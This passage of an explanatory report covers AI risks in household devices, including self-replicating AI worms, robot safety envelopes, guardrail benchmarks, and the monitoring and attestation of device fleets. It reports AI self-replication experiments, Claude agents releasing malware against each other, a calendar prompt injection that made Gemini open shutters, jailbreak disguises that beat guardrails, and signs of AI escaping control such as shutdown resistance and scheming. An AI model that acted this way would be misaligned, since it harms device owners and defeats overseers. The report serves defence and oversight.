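or about 2.9 hours. A network operator could interrupt it at any point in that time. Anthropic expects such transfers to leave a visible trace in network traffic, according to TechRadar, although a television box that *receives* 13 gigabytes in an evening may only be playing a film. One that *sends* as much is far more suspicious. Dividing the model makes each delivery smaller: a fifteenth is less than 0.9 gigabytes and takes under 12 minutes. But a single sender with the same connection still needs 2.9 hours for the whole model.

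The growth rate determines how much cleaning up is enough. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's estimate that such a system might have "a doubling time of days". Suppose that it is three days. The number of infected devices then grows each day by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. If defenders clean a share *c* of them daily, the number stops growing when

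1.26 × (1 − *c*) = 1, so *c* = 1 − 1/1.26 ≈ 0.21.

Defenders must clean about 21% of all infected devices every day to keep the number constant. If they clean 10% a day, the number still doubles every five and a half days, and if they clean 30%, it halves in the same time. They would have to clean half of the infected devices daily if the number doubled each day without cleaning, but only about 9% if it doubled each week.

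With 1,000 infected devices, cleaning 21% a day means cleaning 210, which a maker's support staff might manage by telephone. After twenty days without any cleaning, about 100,000 devices are infected, and 21% is 21,000 a day, each in a different home. At that point only an automatic measure can keep up. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify affected customers and restrict their access to a short list of safe websites. Engadget notes that this worked very well against Mirai. The calculation counts a device as clean once it can no longer reach new victims, even if the worm is still on it and might still infect other devices in the same home.

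The calculation assumes that vulnerable devices remain plentiful. In the Toronto experiment, growth slowed once the worm had infected the easy machines. It would slow on the internet too, but only after the worm had infected many more devices. The calculation also assumes that a cleaned device stays clean. If the owner only restarts or resets the device without fixing the weakness, the worm can reinfect it, and defenders have to clean it again.

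### The dispute over how near the threat is

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. It expects small models that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI might take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or sooner.

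The forecast depends on small models catching up with a much larger one. The model that could direct the spread had 744 billion parameters, and the one that ran on the television boxes had 26 billion. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the separate tasks, as Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports, but they struggle to complete the whole sequence reliably. Small models have improved quickly, so Anthropic's extrapolation is not unreasonable. But it is about what models can do in tests with some of the security removed, and a model that reached the threshold would still have to run at a useful speed on a television box.

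Better hardware could also narrow the gap. TechRadar lists security cameras and conference equipment with built-in chips for running small models as attractive targets. Intelligent terminals are more exposed than the $55 boxes because makers are equipping many of the terminals to run AI on the device.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the technical paper interesting but saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a worm that improvises and runs on many devices may leave defenders no single place to shut it down. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that nobody yet knows how likely this is: "it's not zero, but nor is it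 guaranteed".

The experts who spoke to Engadget later in October disagreed more about when such models will come, and how much difference they will make, than about whether they will come. Chris Canal, who heads EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, would have put the date around the summer of 2027. Bailey also expects self-replicating models, but he did not find Anthropic's demonstration compelling because it took place in an emulated network that was trivially easy to enter. He thinks AI will mainly change the economics, by taking over work that botnet authors now do by hand. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing soon after the warning, which raises the suspicion that the warning was marketing. Canal thinks it is more likely that the company fears its competitors will be reckless.

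Another critic, an expert named Watkins quoted in Live Science's article on Palisade's experiment, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is more worried about attackers than about AI systems that roam the internet by themselves. Watkins says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would also attract attention. These are strong arguments against the escape of a very large model but weaker ones against a 13-gigabyte worm spreading through unmonitored homes.

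The available damage estimates concern human attackers. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied people who use AI to write worms that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and they think worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. They think most attackers are held back by the difficulty of finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives extensive control and needs no action by the user.

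Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months. In that scenario, the respondents' median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so Halstead and Righetti treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. These dates, given before Mythos appeared, now look too late.

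These figures do not apply directly to household devices. Elite exploits are scarce because large companies maintain widely used software carefully. An attacker needs no such exploit to take over a television box with an open maintenance interface, so the scarcity that protects hospitals and banks from amateurs does not protect the box. But a hijacked box holds little data worth destroying, and the harm would come mostly from what an attacker does with a great many of them, as with Mirai.

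A worm that a person releases can also outlast that person's control. The Toronto researchers built theirs to spread, so it provides no evidence that an AI would start spreading unasked. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to showing this, in which Claude agents with competing assignments released such malware against one another. Whether a person or an AI started the outbreak hardly matters at first to the owner of an infected camera, since a stranger's software has taken over the device either way. It matters when investigators try to end the outbreak, because they can arrest a criminal or persuade one to send a stop command, but an AI worm without an operator leaves them neither option.

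Developers of freely downloadable models cannot be relied on to prevent misuse either. Canal says that no robust method exists for building safeguards against misuse into these models, and that his company's work with the research group FAR.AI found that almost any published technique for removing safeguards works. The remaining defences are in the devices and their networks. Bailey recommends installing updates, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords, and expects that "even misbehaving agents are going to have a hard time" against devices protected this way.

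## Limiting what a device can do

A safety envelope is the set of states and actions that a device is allowed, enforced by a separate, simpler mechanism regardless of what the AI decides. The AI proposes a movement or a payment, and the mechanism permits, corrects or blocks it. In the robot that carries soup, the mechanism could be a small program on its own chip that caps the speed whenever the gripper is holding something. Engineers can check such a program line by line, which nobody can do with a model of several billion parameters.

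The envelope is only as reliable as its separation from the AI. An intruder with complete control of a Unitree robot could presumably rewrite a speed limit stored beside the AI's software, but not one on a chip that takes no commands from the network. If the separation holds, the limit applies whether a command is faulty, comes from a stranger or comes from an AI working against its owner.

### Run-time assurance

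Makers test devices before sale, but a device in a kitchen will eventually meet a situation that nobody tested. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends adding run-time assurance, which checks the device while it operates. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, which may be complex and offers no guarantees; a high-assurance controller, which is slower or clumsier but keeps the system safe; and a decision module, which switches between them.

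In the household robot, the AI is the high-performance controller, and the backup is a short program that slows the robot, keeps the pan level and comes to a halt. Several times a second, the following happens:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as crossing the kitchen at 1.5 metres a second.
2. The decision module calculates where the robot would be at the next check, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the command.
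3. The module tests whether the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over immediately and keeps control until the robot is well away from the boundary.

The module has to look ahead because a backup that takes over at the boundary acts too late. The states from which the backup is certain to succeed form its region of attraction. Engineers have to prove how large this region is, and a cautious proof gives a small one, so the backup interrupts the AI in situations that were safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces these unnecessary interruptions for mobile robots by keeping several backup controllers and choosing between them according to the situation. In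 the researchers' tests, the robots stayed safe even when faults were deliberately introduced, and the method also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

A second copy of the AI would make a poor backup. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies share design faults, which are common in learned components, so the backup should work by a different method or use different sensors. For example, if both controllers rely on the same camera and it fogs up, neither will detect a child.

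### Control barrier functions and braking distance

A control barrier function puts the boundary into a formula. Let *x* be the state of the robot, such as its position and speed, and let *h*(*x*) be a safety margin that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. A safety filter then allows only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*(*x*),

where *α* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero, it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the margin starts at *h*₀ and the condition always holds, the margin after time *t* is at least *h*₀ · e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero.

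Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at *v* = 1.5 m/s, needs 0.2 seconds to react, and can brake at *b* = 2 m/s². It covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m before the brakes act and *v*²/(2*b*) = 2.25/4 ≈ 0.56 m while braking, or about 0.86 m in all. The margin is therefore the distance *d* to the wall minus this stopping distance:

*h* = *d* − (0.2*v* + *v*²/(2*b*)).

With *α* = 2 per second, the robot may keep its full speed as long as 1.5 ≤ 2*h*, that is, until the margin falls to 0.75 m and the wall is 1.61 m away. After that, the filter allows only commands that slow the robot enough. Such a command always exists, because full braking from 1.5 m/s shortens the stopping distance at 1.9 m/s, faster than the robot approaches the wall.

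A badly chosen margin removes this protection even if the formula is correct. If an engineer sets *h* = *d*, the same condition lets the robot drive at full speed until it is 0.75 m from the wall. It needs 0.86 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.67 m/s.

A filter can leave the AI in control and change each command only as much as necessary, whereas Simplex hands over to another controller. However, according to Jäger and colleagues, a filter must continuously solve an optimisation problem and can cause chattering, which is rapid switching between commands.

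### Sensor errors and slippery floors

Even if the filter calculates correctly, the guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. Suppose the robot starts to react when its sensor reports that the wall is 0.86 m away, but the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.2 m. The robot then hits the wall at about 0.89 m/s. Suppose instead that the sensor is accurate but a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s². The robot now needs about 1.43 m to stop and hits the wall at 1.06 m/s, 70% of its original speed.

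Cameras are of limited help with the floor. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain, and that a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. A person's position can go out of date in the same way. The robot takes 0.95 seconds to stop, and a child walking towards it at 1 m/s covers another 0.95 m in that time, which brings the total distance the robot needs to 1.81 m.

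An attacker can also supply the wrong numbers. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, describes false signals that impair a robot's laser scanner and adds that an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. The envelope needs a second source of information, such as a bumper switch or a sensor that measures wheel slip, but it doesn't need to determine which of the two causes occurred.

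The engineers can also set the speed limit for the worst case, a wet floor and the faulty sensor. To stop within 0.86 m under those conditions, the robot must not exceed about 0.97 m/s, roughly two thirds of its original speed. Makers who want a fast robot have a reason to assume dry floors, so a supervisor should ask what braking performance and sensor error the maker assumed.

### Dangerous tasks within physical limits

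The main objection to physical envelopes is that much harm involves no excessive speed or force. A robot moving slowly and gently can still put a metal bowl in the microwave or hand a toddler a bottle of pills. A filter that only reads text will also miss some dangers because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an instruction with no harmful words can lead to a dangerous action in the wrong surroundings.

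Researchers have therefore built guardrails that judge what an action means. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes one that receives each proposed action and the robot's camera image and identifies any hazard, so that the robot's model can propose a safer action. Other guardrails check the user's instruction before the robot starts planning, or check the plan once it is finished.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guardrails in a simulated home. They took 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that lead to fires, electric shocks or poisoning, and disguised them with five known methods for getting round an AI's safeguards. Without a guardrail, the robot caused the intended harm in 47.7% of cases when GPT-4o did the planning. Every guardrail reduced this, to between 35.6% and 5.8%. The team also gave the robot 300 harmless tasks,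 and these show what the protection cost:

| Guardrail | Harm caused under attack | Harmless instructions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | none | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules, checked before each movement) | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (AI model, reads the plan) | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| RoboSafe (rules applied by a language model before each movement) | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

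The strictest guardrail made the robot almost useless and made harmless tasks take more than four times as long. AgentSpec, the mechanism closest to a true safety envelope, uses fixed rules and added almost no delay, but it prevented only about a quarter of the harm. Judging meaning requires giving the guardrail its own language model, which engineers cannot verify as they can a speed limit. The best compromise in the test was to run Llama Guard on the instruction before any planning, which blocked only 2.7% of harmless instructions and reduced harm to 20.1%.

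The attacker's wording makes a large difference. On average, 40% of the dangerous instructions passed this version of Llama Guard, but 67% did when the attacker had rewritten them in harmless language. The guardrails did worse when they were also given the camera image. When checking instructions, EMBGuard missed 64% of the dangerous ones with the image and 33% without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that a picture full of ordinary household objects distracts the model from the suspicious wording.

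These percentages do not show how often a robot in a real home will do something dangerous. Every dangerous instruction came from a simulated attacker, and GPT-4o is now an old model, though the guardrails ranked the same with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. The robot without a guardrail also failed at a third of the harmless tasks, so it probably lacked the skill to carry out some of the dangerous instructions, and a more capable robot might carry out more of them. The attacks targeted the robot's planner, and attacks tailored to the guardrail would probably succeed more often.

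The objection is therefore largely correct, and guardrails only partly answer it. Limiting what the robot can reach is more dependable. Locking the medicine cupboard so that the robot cannot open it protects the toddler even if every model misjudges the situation.

### Permissions on phones and home hubs

Makers of phones and home hubs can limit what these devices do through permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the rights it needs for its current task and loses them afterwards. An assistant ordering dinner, for example, needs access to the restaurant app and the address, but not to the photo library or the front-door lock.

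An assistant's permission to read should be separate from its permission to act. The calendar attack in Tel Aviv worked only because Gemini had both. A hub could withdraw the assistant's permission to operate appliances once it has read text from an outside source, and restore it when the user gives a new instruction. This would prevent the attack without requiring the model to detect it. It would also inconvenience users who want the heating to follow their calendar.

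A spending cap limits the loss when the other measures fail. With a cap of 300 yuan a day, an agent that misunderstands every order can waste at most that much. The payment service has to enforce the cap, since an agent that controls the phone might change a setting stored on it. A fleet needs a further limit, because the same fault in a million phones could still cost 300 million yuan in a day.

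The device can ask for confirmation before it makes a payment, deletes something, messages another person or operates a door lock. But an agent that simulates taps can also tap "Confirm", so the confirmation must require something the agent cannot supply, such as a fingerprint. The text on the screen should come from the bank or the lock, because a deceived agent may describe a payment to a fraudster as the electricity bill.

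### The dispute over the Doubao phone

The companies whose apps an agent operates may also want a say in what it can do. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. *Why ByteDance's AI phone is getting blocked by China's biggest apps* (Singh, 2025) reports that the 30,000 phones sold out quickly. The assistant could find a product in a social media post, compare its price across shops and place the order, but left the payment to the user.

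It did this through the operating system, with access to the screen and every app. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, likens this access to a master key. ZTE granted the access without the app developers' consent, which surprised Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted by his university, SMU in Singapore.

Within days, apps began blocking the assistant. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that WeChat logged users out, citing an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had taken no specific action against Doubao. Its claim is plausible because such apps monitor how users swipe, scroll and pause, and treat unusual patterns as suspicious (Kenh14, *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*). Some banking apps told customers to switch the assistant off before transferring money.

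According to 中新经纬 (2026), in *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”*, the banks feared that customers could lose money, since an agent may press the wrong button and a transfer is often hard to reverse. They also feared that private messages and notifications would reach a server through screen recordings, and nobody had settled who would pay for a mistake. A security executive quoted by Singh asked whether the user, Doubao or his own company would be responsible if money went to the wrong person. ByteDance had said that the assistant paused at passwords and payments. Its white paper, translated in Phala's *Doubao Phone*, adds that models on the phone process highly sensitive data without sending it elsewhere. These measures limit some of what the agent reads and does, but they don't settle who is liable.

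The app companies also had commercial reasons for refusing access. When an agent chooses the product, the customer sees fewer of the advertisements and search results that shops pay for. 萬 adds in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that ByteDance sells advertising and runs an online shopping business, so its rivals would be giving a competitor access to their apps.

ByteDance first suspended the assistant's functions for games, banking and online payments. When it released a consumer version on 14 September 2026, it also published a protocol that let apps declare what they allowed. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only apps that had agreed. ByteDance then began to give it access, according to risk, to all apps that had not refused. Developers can refuse all access, or bar the assistant from reading sensitive pages, entering text, changing settings, or publishing and deleting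 content.

By 14 October, 155 apps had refused the assistant entirely, 89 of them from Tencent, Alibaba and their partners. Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* reports that a week later ByteDance itself restricted the assistant's use of banking, payment and credit apps, and the list grew to 166.

The protocol has two weaknesses. First, it assumes consent unless a developer refuses, so the assistant may operate the app of a small developer who has never heard of the protocol. China's industry ministry reversed this default on 6 November by requiring an app's declared consent before an agent may call it, according to IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Second, a refusal works only if ByteDance's software applies it. A bank's own controls do not depend on ByteDance, though an agent that swiped more like a person might evade them.

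Other companies use interfaces that the apps provide for the purpose. According to 世界新聞網's *中國AI代理熱 引爆平台生態戰*, Alibaba's Qwen assistant books hotels and orders food through such interfaces, with a complete log of its actions, while the phone maker StepFun has agreements with nearly a hundred companies. WeChat refuses Doubao, but according to 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*, it lets the AI on phones from Honor and others call some of its functions with authorisation.

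This fits both explanations of the dispute. An authorised interface is safer because the app's owner chooses which functions to expose and can see when an agent is calling. It also lets the owner decide which competitors get access. For supervision, the interface is clearly better than simulated taps, but it limits users' agents to what the app companies have agreed to.

### Approval without reading

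Many of these safeguards end by asking the user a question, and users may tap "yes" without reading it. There is little evidence on how often this happens with agents. Xu's *Analysis of Research Status of AI Enabled Intelligent Terminal Implementation* treats it as uncertain whether repeated questions will make users dissatisfied, but does not measure this.

Users might stop reading a robot's safety questions carefully if most of them are false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 instructions to a household robot is dangerous, and the robot asks its owner about every instruction that Llama Guard flags. At the rates that Wang and colleagues measured for the best version of Llama Guard, 1,000 instructions would produce about 27 false alarms and 0.6 justified ones, or about 45 unnecessary questions for each useful one.

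The device should therefore ask the user rarely. Xu discusses asking whenever the AI's confidence in its interpretation falls below a threshold, which helps with vague requests but not when a model is confidently wrong or has accepted a stranger's instruction. It is better to base the decision on the consequences of the action, so that the device always asks before a money transfer, however confident the AI is, and never before switching on a lamp. A banker quoted by 中新经纬 proposes this for payments, with a mandatory second check by a person before any high-risk step.

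Some irreversible acts can also be made reversible. If a bank holds an agent's transfers to new recipients for an hour, the user can still cancel one approved by mistake. Deleted photos can stay in a bin for a month. Opening a front door cannot be undone in this way, so the device should not allow the agent to do it. This limit requires no decision from the owner, so it works even when the owner is not paying attention.

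## Detecting that a device is out of control

A safety envelope limits the damage a device can do, but it does not alert anyone when something is wrong. Suppose a household robot's decision module used to override the AI twice a day and now does so two hundred times. The robot is still within its limits, but its camera may be failing, a stranger may be giving it orders, or the latest version of its model may be worse than the previous one. A supervisor needs to notice the change before the robot meets a situation that the envelope does not cover.

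### From the device to someone who can act

In a simple arrangement, a program on the robot counts the overrides and sends the number to the maker's server every hour. The server compares it with the numbers from other robots and raises an alert, and an employee decides whether to restrict the robot, call the owner or do nothing. This process can fail at any step. The alert may go to the owner's phone while the owner is asleep, or to an employee without the authority to stop the robot.

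Where a check runs determines what it can find. A check on the robot can use the camera image and the AI's proposed commands. The home router handles only traffic, so a check there can use the destination and volume of the data. The maker's server has records of the whole fleet and of the accounts that command it. When a stranger's app connected to thousands of DJI vacuum cleaners, the robots kept cleaning normally, so no check on a robot would have found anything. A rule on the server that flagged any customer account connected to more than twenty robots would have detected the app's access at once.

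The people who notice a problem often cannot solve it themselves. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, found that many incidents required police or firefighters to contact the company's remote staff or disable the vehicle by hand. Among remote staff at the robotaxi company Waymo, only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

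### Behaviour logs and event recorders

A useful log records the commands, motor responses and original instructions that investigators need, as well as the AI model's version, who was connected, and any change the safety envelope made to the AI's command.

At 200 bytes an entry and ten entries a second, such a text log grows by about 173 megabytes a day, while video at two megabits a second takes up 21.6 gigabytes. Makers can keep the log and handle the video the way event recorders in cars handle speed and braking data. These recorders continually overwrite the last few seconds and save them only after a trigger such as a collision. This method misses problems that don't set off the trigger, such as a stranger quietly watching through the camera or a robot throwing away the wrong letter.

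An intruder who controls the device can also rewrite its log. Engineers can make this detectable with a hash, a short number calculated from data that changes completely if the data changes at all. Each entry *e*ₙ gets a hash that also depends on the one before it,

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

and the device sends the latest hash to an outside server every minute. If someone later alters an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match the server's copies. But this protects only what the device recorded before the intrusion. From then on, the intruder can write false entries and chain them correctly, so investigators need evidence from outside the device, such as the router's records. An intruder who switches the log off gives the server a warning, provided the server expects a message at fixed intervals.

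A log is also useless until somebody examines it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied the monitoring of AI coding agents inside AI companies. They reconstructed a typical arrangement from public documents. One AI system reads the agents' activity, a second filters the alerts, and a small team reviews some tens of cases a week, about half an hour after the agent has finished. They consider it a hazard if critical data reaches people only through automatic filters, because nobody can then see what the filters removed. A maker with millions of devices will depend on such filters far more.

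### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a cryptographic report by which a device shows a remote party what software it started with. It relies on a security chip with a private key that never leaves it. As the device starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and the chip stores these measurements so that later programs cannot erase them. The check then proceeds as follows:

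1. The server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, so that the device cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The chip combines this number with the stored measurements.
3. It signs the result with its private key, and the device sends back the signed reply.
4. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with those of approved software.

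An intruder who has replaced the robot's software cannot produce a correct reply without breaking the chip or stealing its key. Blocking the reply does not help the intruder if the server treats a missing reply as a failure.

A correct reply shows which software started, but it does not reveal whether an attacker has since altered a running program, because the measurements are taken at start-up. It also does not show that the approved software is safe. Every vulnerable Unitree robot could have passed the check, because the weakness was in the official software. The AI that opened the shutters in Tel Aviv could have passed too, because the calendar invitation that misled it left its software unchanged. An AI that works against its supervisors could also pass if the maker shipped it that way.

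For an intelligent terminal, the measurements should include the AI model's parameters as well as the ordinary programs. They still cover only the part of the AI that runs on the device, so a maker that wants to prove which model controls the device must also attest its servers.

### Declared network behaviour

A lamp should not need to contact a bank, and a network can enforce such expectations with Manufacturer Usage Descriptions (MUD), a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2019 as RFC 8520. When the lamp joins the network, it sends the web address of a file written by its manufacturer. The network's equipment downloads the file, checks the manufacturer's signature, and reads which connections the lamp needs. The router can then block or report all others.

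Checking a device's behaviour against its declaration works well for devices with few purposes. An infected camera violates its declaration as soon as it starts scanning neighbouring devices or sending gigabytes of an AI model to unknown addresses. But a phone agent may need to visit any website its user mentions, so an accurate declaration would have to allow almost everything.

A declaration covers which devices and servers communicate, but not what their messages mean, so commands that reached DJI's robots through DJI's own servers would have counted as permitted traffic. The maker writes the declaration, so it can include connections that the owner would not want. Even so, a declaration would have given buyers of Unitree's G1 humanoid a way to learn about its permanent connections to outside servers.

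An infected device might announce the address of a more permissive file, unless a certificate ties the device to the correct one. Old, unsupported devices are the easiest to hijack, and they may have no file unless the network's operator writes one.

### Comparing devices across a fleet

Anomaly detection compares each device with others of the same model and software version, so it does not need a list of permitted programs or connections. The maker collects figures for the comparison, such as messages per hour, motor current and overrides by the safety envelope. If robots of one type average four overrides a day with a standard deviation of two, a robot with 40 is 18 standard deviations above the average and deserves attention, even if nobody has seen its fault before. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2026), a report by the Chinese research institute CAICT, describes new power plants and coal-chemical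 projects that require this kind of detection in their AI modules, together with checks that nobody has altered the model.

Comparing devices with each other fails when they all change together. If a bad update makes every robot drive too fast, none of them stands out. The maker can instead compare the fleet with its own past behaviour, but then every legitimate update also looks like an anomaly. Carlucci and colleagues describe this problem for coding agents, whose behaviour changes overnight when the company replaces the model, while the monitors are still calibrated to the old one.

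The normal behaviour of an AI is hard to specify. A washing machine runs a fixed set of programmes, but a household robot does whatever its owners ask. A new baby may change the robot's routine more than an intruder would. Tests before sale do not provide a reliable baseline either. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning or memory behaved more safely in tests than in real use.

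Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators that an AI is escaping control, including deception, resistance to shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, and gradual drift in behaviour. Fleet data can reveal a device that keeps moving after a stop command or repeatedly requests new permissions. It is much less likely to reveal scheming, which they define as covert. Their warning scale rises from isolated incidents in deployed products at level 2 to consistent patterns across different deployments at level 3. Telling these levels apart requires comparing incidents from several makers.

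### Why most alerts can be false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when compromised devices are rare. Let *N* be the number of devices, *C* the number compromised, *s* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of healthy devices that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is

*sC* / (*sC* + *f*(*N* − *C*)).

Suppose that 100 of 10 million devices are compromised, and that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 99 compromised devices and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alerts are correct. If an employee needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes more than 830 hours.

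| Situation | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 100 devices compromised | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| A second, independent check of the same quality must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| The second check repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | about 2,000 | 5% |
| One check, 100,000 devices compromised | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

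A second check helps a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two programs that read the same log will both flag a family whose device use changes after a baby is born. Combining unusual traffic with a failed attestation is better because the evidence comes from different sources.

Intrusions that leave the software unchanged always pass attestation, so requiring both checks to agree would miss all of them, a drawback the table does not show. The maker should therefore use the second check to decide which alerts to examine first, not to dismiss the rest.

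In the last row, the original detector becomes reliable only because the number of compromised devices has risen from 100 to 100,000, all of which the maker must now clean.

False alarms can wear down a maker's staff as well as its customers. CAICT names high false-alarm rates as a problem in telecommunications companies' security work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards could erode when staff remove monitoring rules that have never produced a correct alert. Staff are especially likely to remove a rule meant to catch a rare but catastrophic event.

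### Detection has to be faster than the harm

A correct alert is of no use if it comes too late. The times needed to detect the problem, decide what to do, send the command and bring the device to a safe state must together be shorter than the time until the harm occurs:

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(send) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm).

Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement of this kind with the hazard analysis method STPA. One unsafe command they identify is a shutdown order that reaches an AI agent after it has done damage. The signal may have waited in a queue, or the person in charge may have recognised the problem immediately but had to follow a slow procedure.

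Under this requirement, the suitable supervisor depends on the harm. The household robot needs 0.95 seconds to stop from full speed. If it will reach a child in two seconds, it must start braking within 1.05 seconds, which in practice requires an automatic check on the robot itself. Holding a bank transfer for an hour leaves time to call the customer. When strangers can watch through a camera, the harm begins at once, so a repair that takes more than a week, as DJI's did, can only limit the harm.

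Slowing the device down is an option when supervision cannot be made faster. Carlucci and colleagues propose that the system throttle an AI that outruns its overseers, or hold back its outputs until they catch up. OpenAI built a related measure into its ChatGPT agent in 2025. According to CAICT, when the agent is using the customer's e-mail or online bank, it pauses if the customer leaves the session or is inactive for a long time.

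The study by Carlucci and colleagues is about coding agents at an imaginary company, and they did not confirm that the hazards it describes occur in practice. But the inequality depends only on the order of events, so it applies equally to robots and phones.

### Remote human operators

Robotaxis provide the best public data on people who supervise machines remotely. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes how an operator takes over. The car brings itself to a safe state and sends a notification. The operator connects, identifies the task and assesses the situation before taking control. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) measured separately how long operators took to accept a request and how long they then took to handle it. It also notes that by law remote operation must not be time-critical, which is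 sensible because the operator's work begins only after the car has dealt with the immediate danger.

Network delay alone can be significant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on answers from seven American companies and gives average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice.

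A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 7 metres while a message goes to an operator abroad and the reply comes back. If the operator needs two seconds to react (an invented and optimistic figure), the car covers another 28 metres. The operator's advice can still be useful at this speed, but the car has to do its own emergency braking.

Most operators do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond when a car requests information, and that the car can reject their advice. A car that makes a wrong judgment with high confidence therefore does not send a request. The car's ability to reject advice is not a reliable safeguard either. All seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect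 information from an operator.

Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. The Chinese company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, while its rival Pony.ai has 20, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three cars. China previously required the same ratio but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

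A high ratio of cars to operators suggests that cars rarely need help, and it lowers costs, but it does not show how operators would cope if many cars needed help at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study in which 23 participants handled up to four requests at a time, suggests that operators have trouble switching between vehicles and understanding several situations at once. If 1,000 cars asked for help simultaneously and each request took one minute, 70 operators would need more than 14 minutes to handle them all, even with no time lost between requests.

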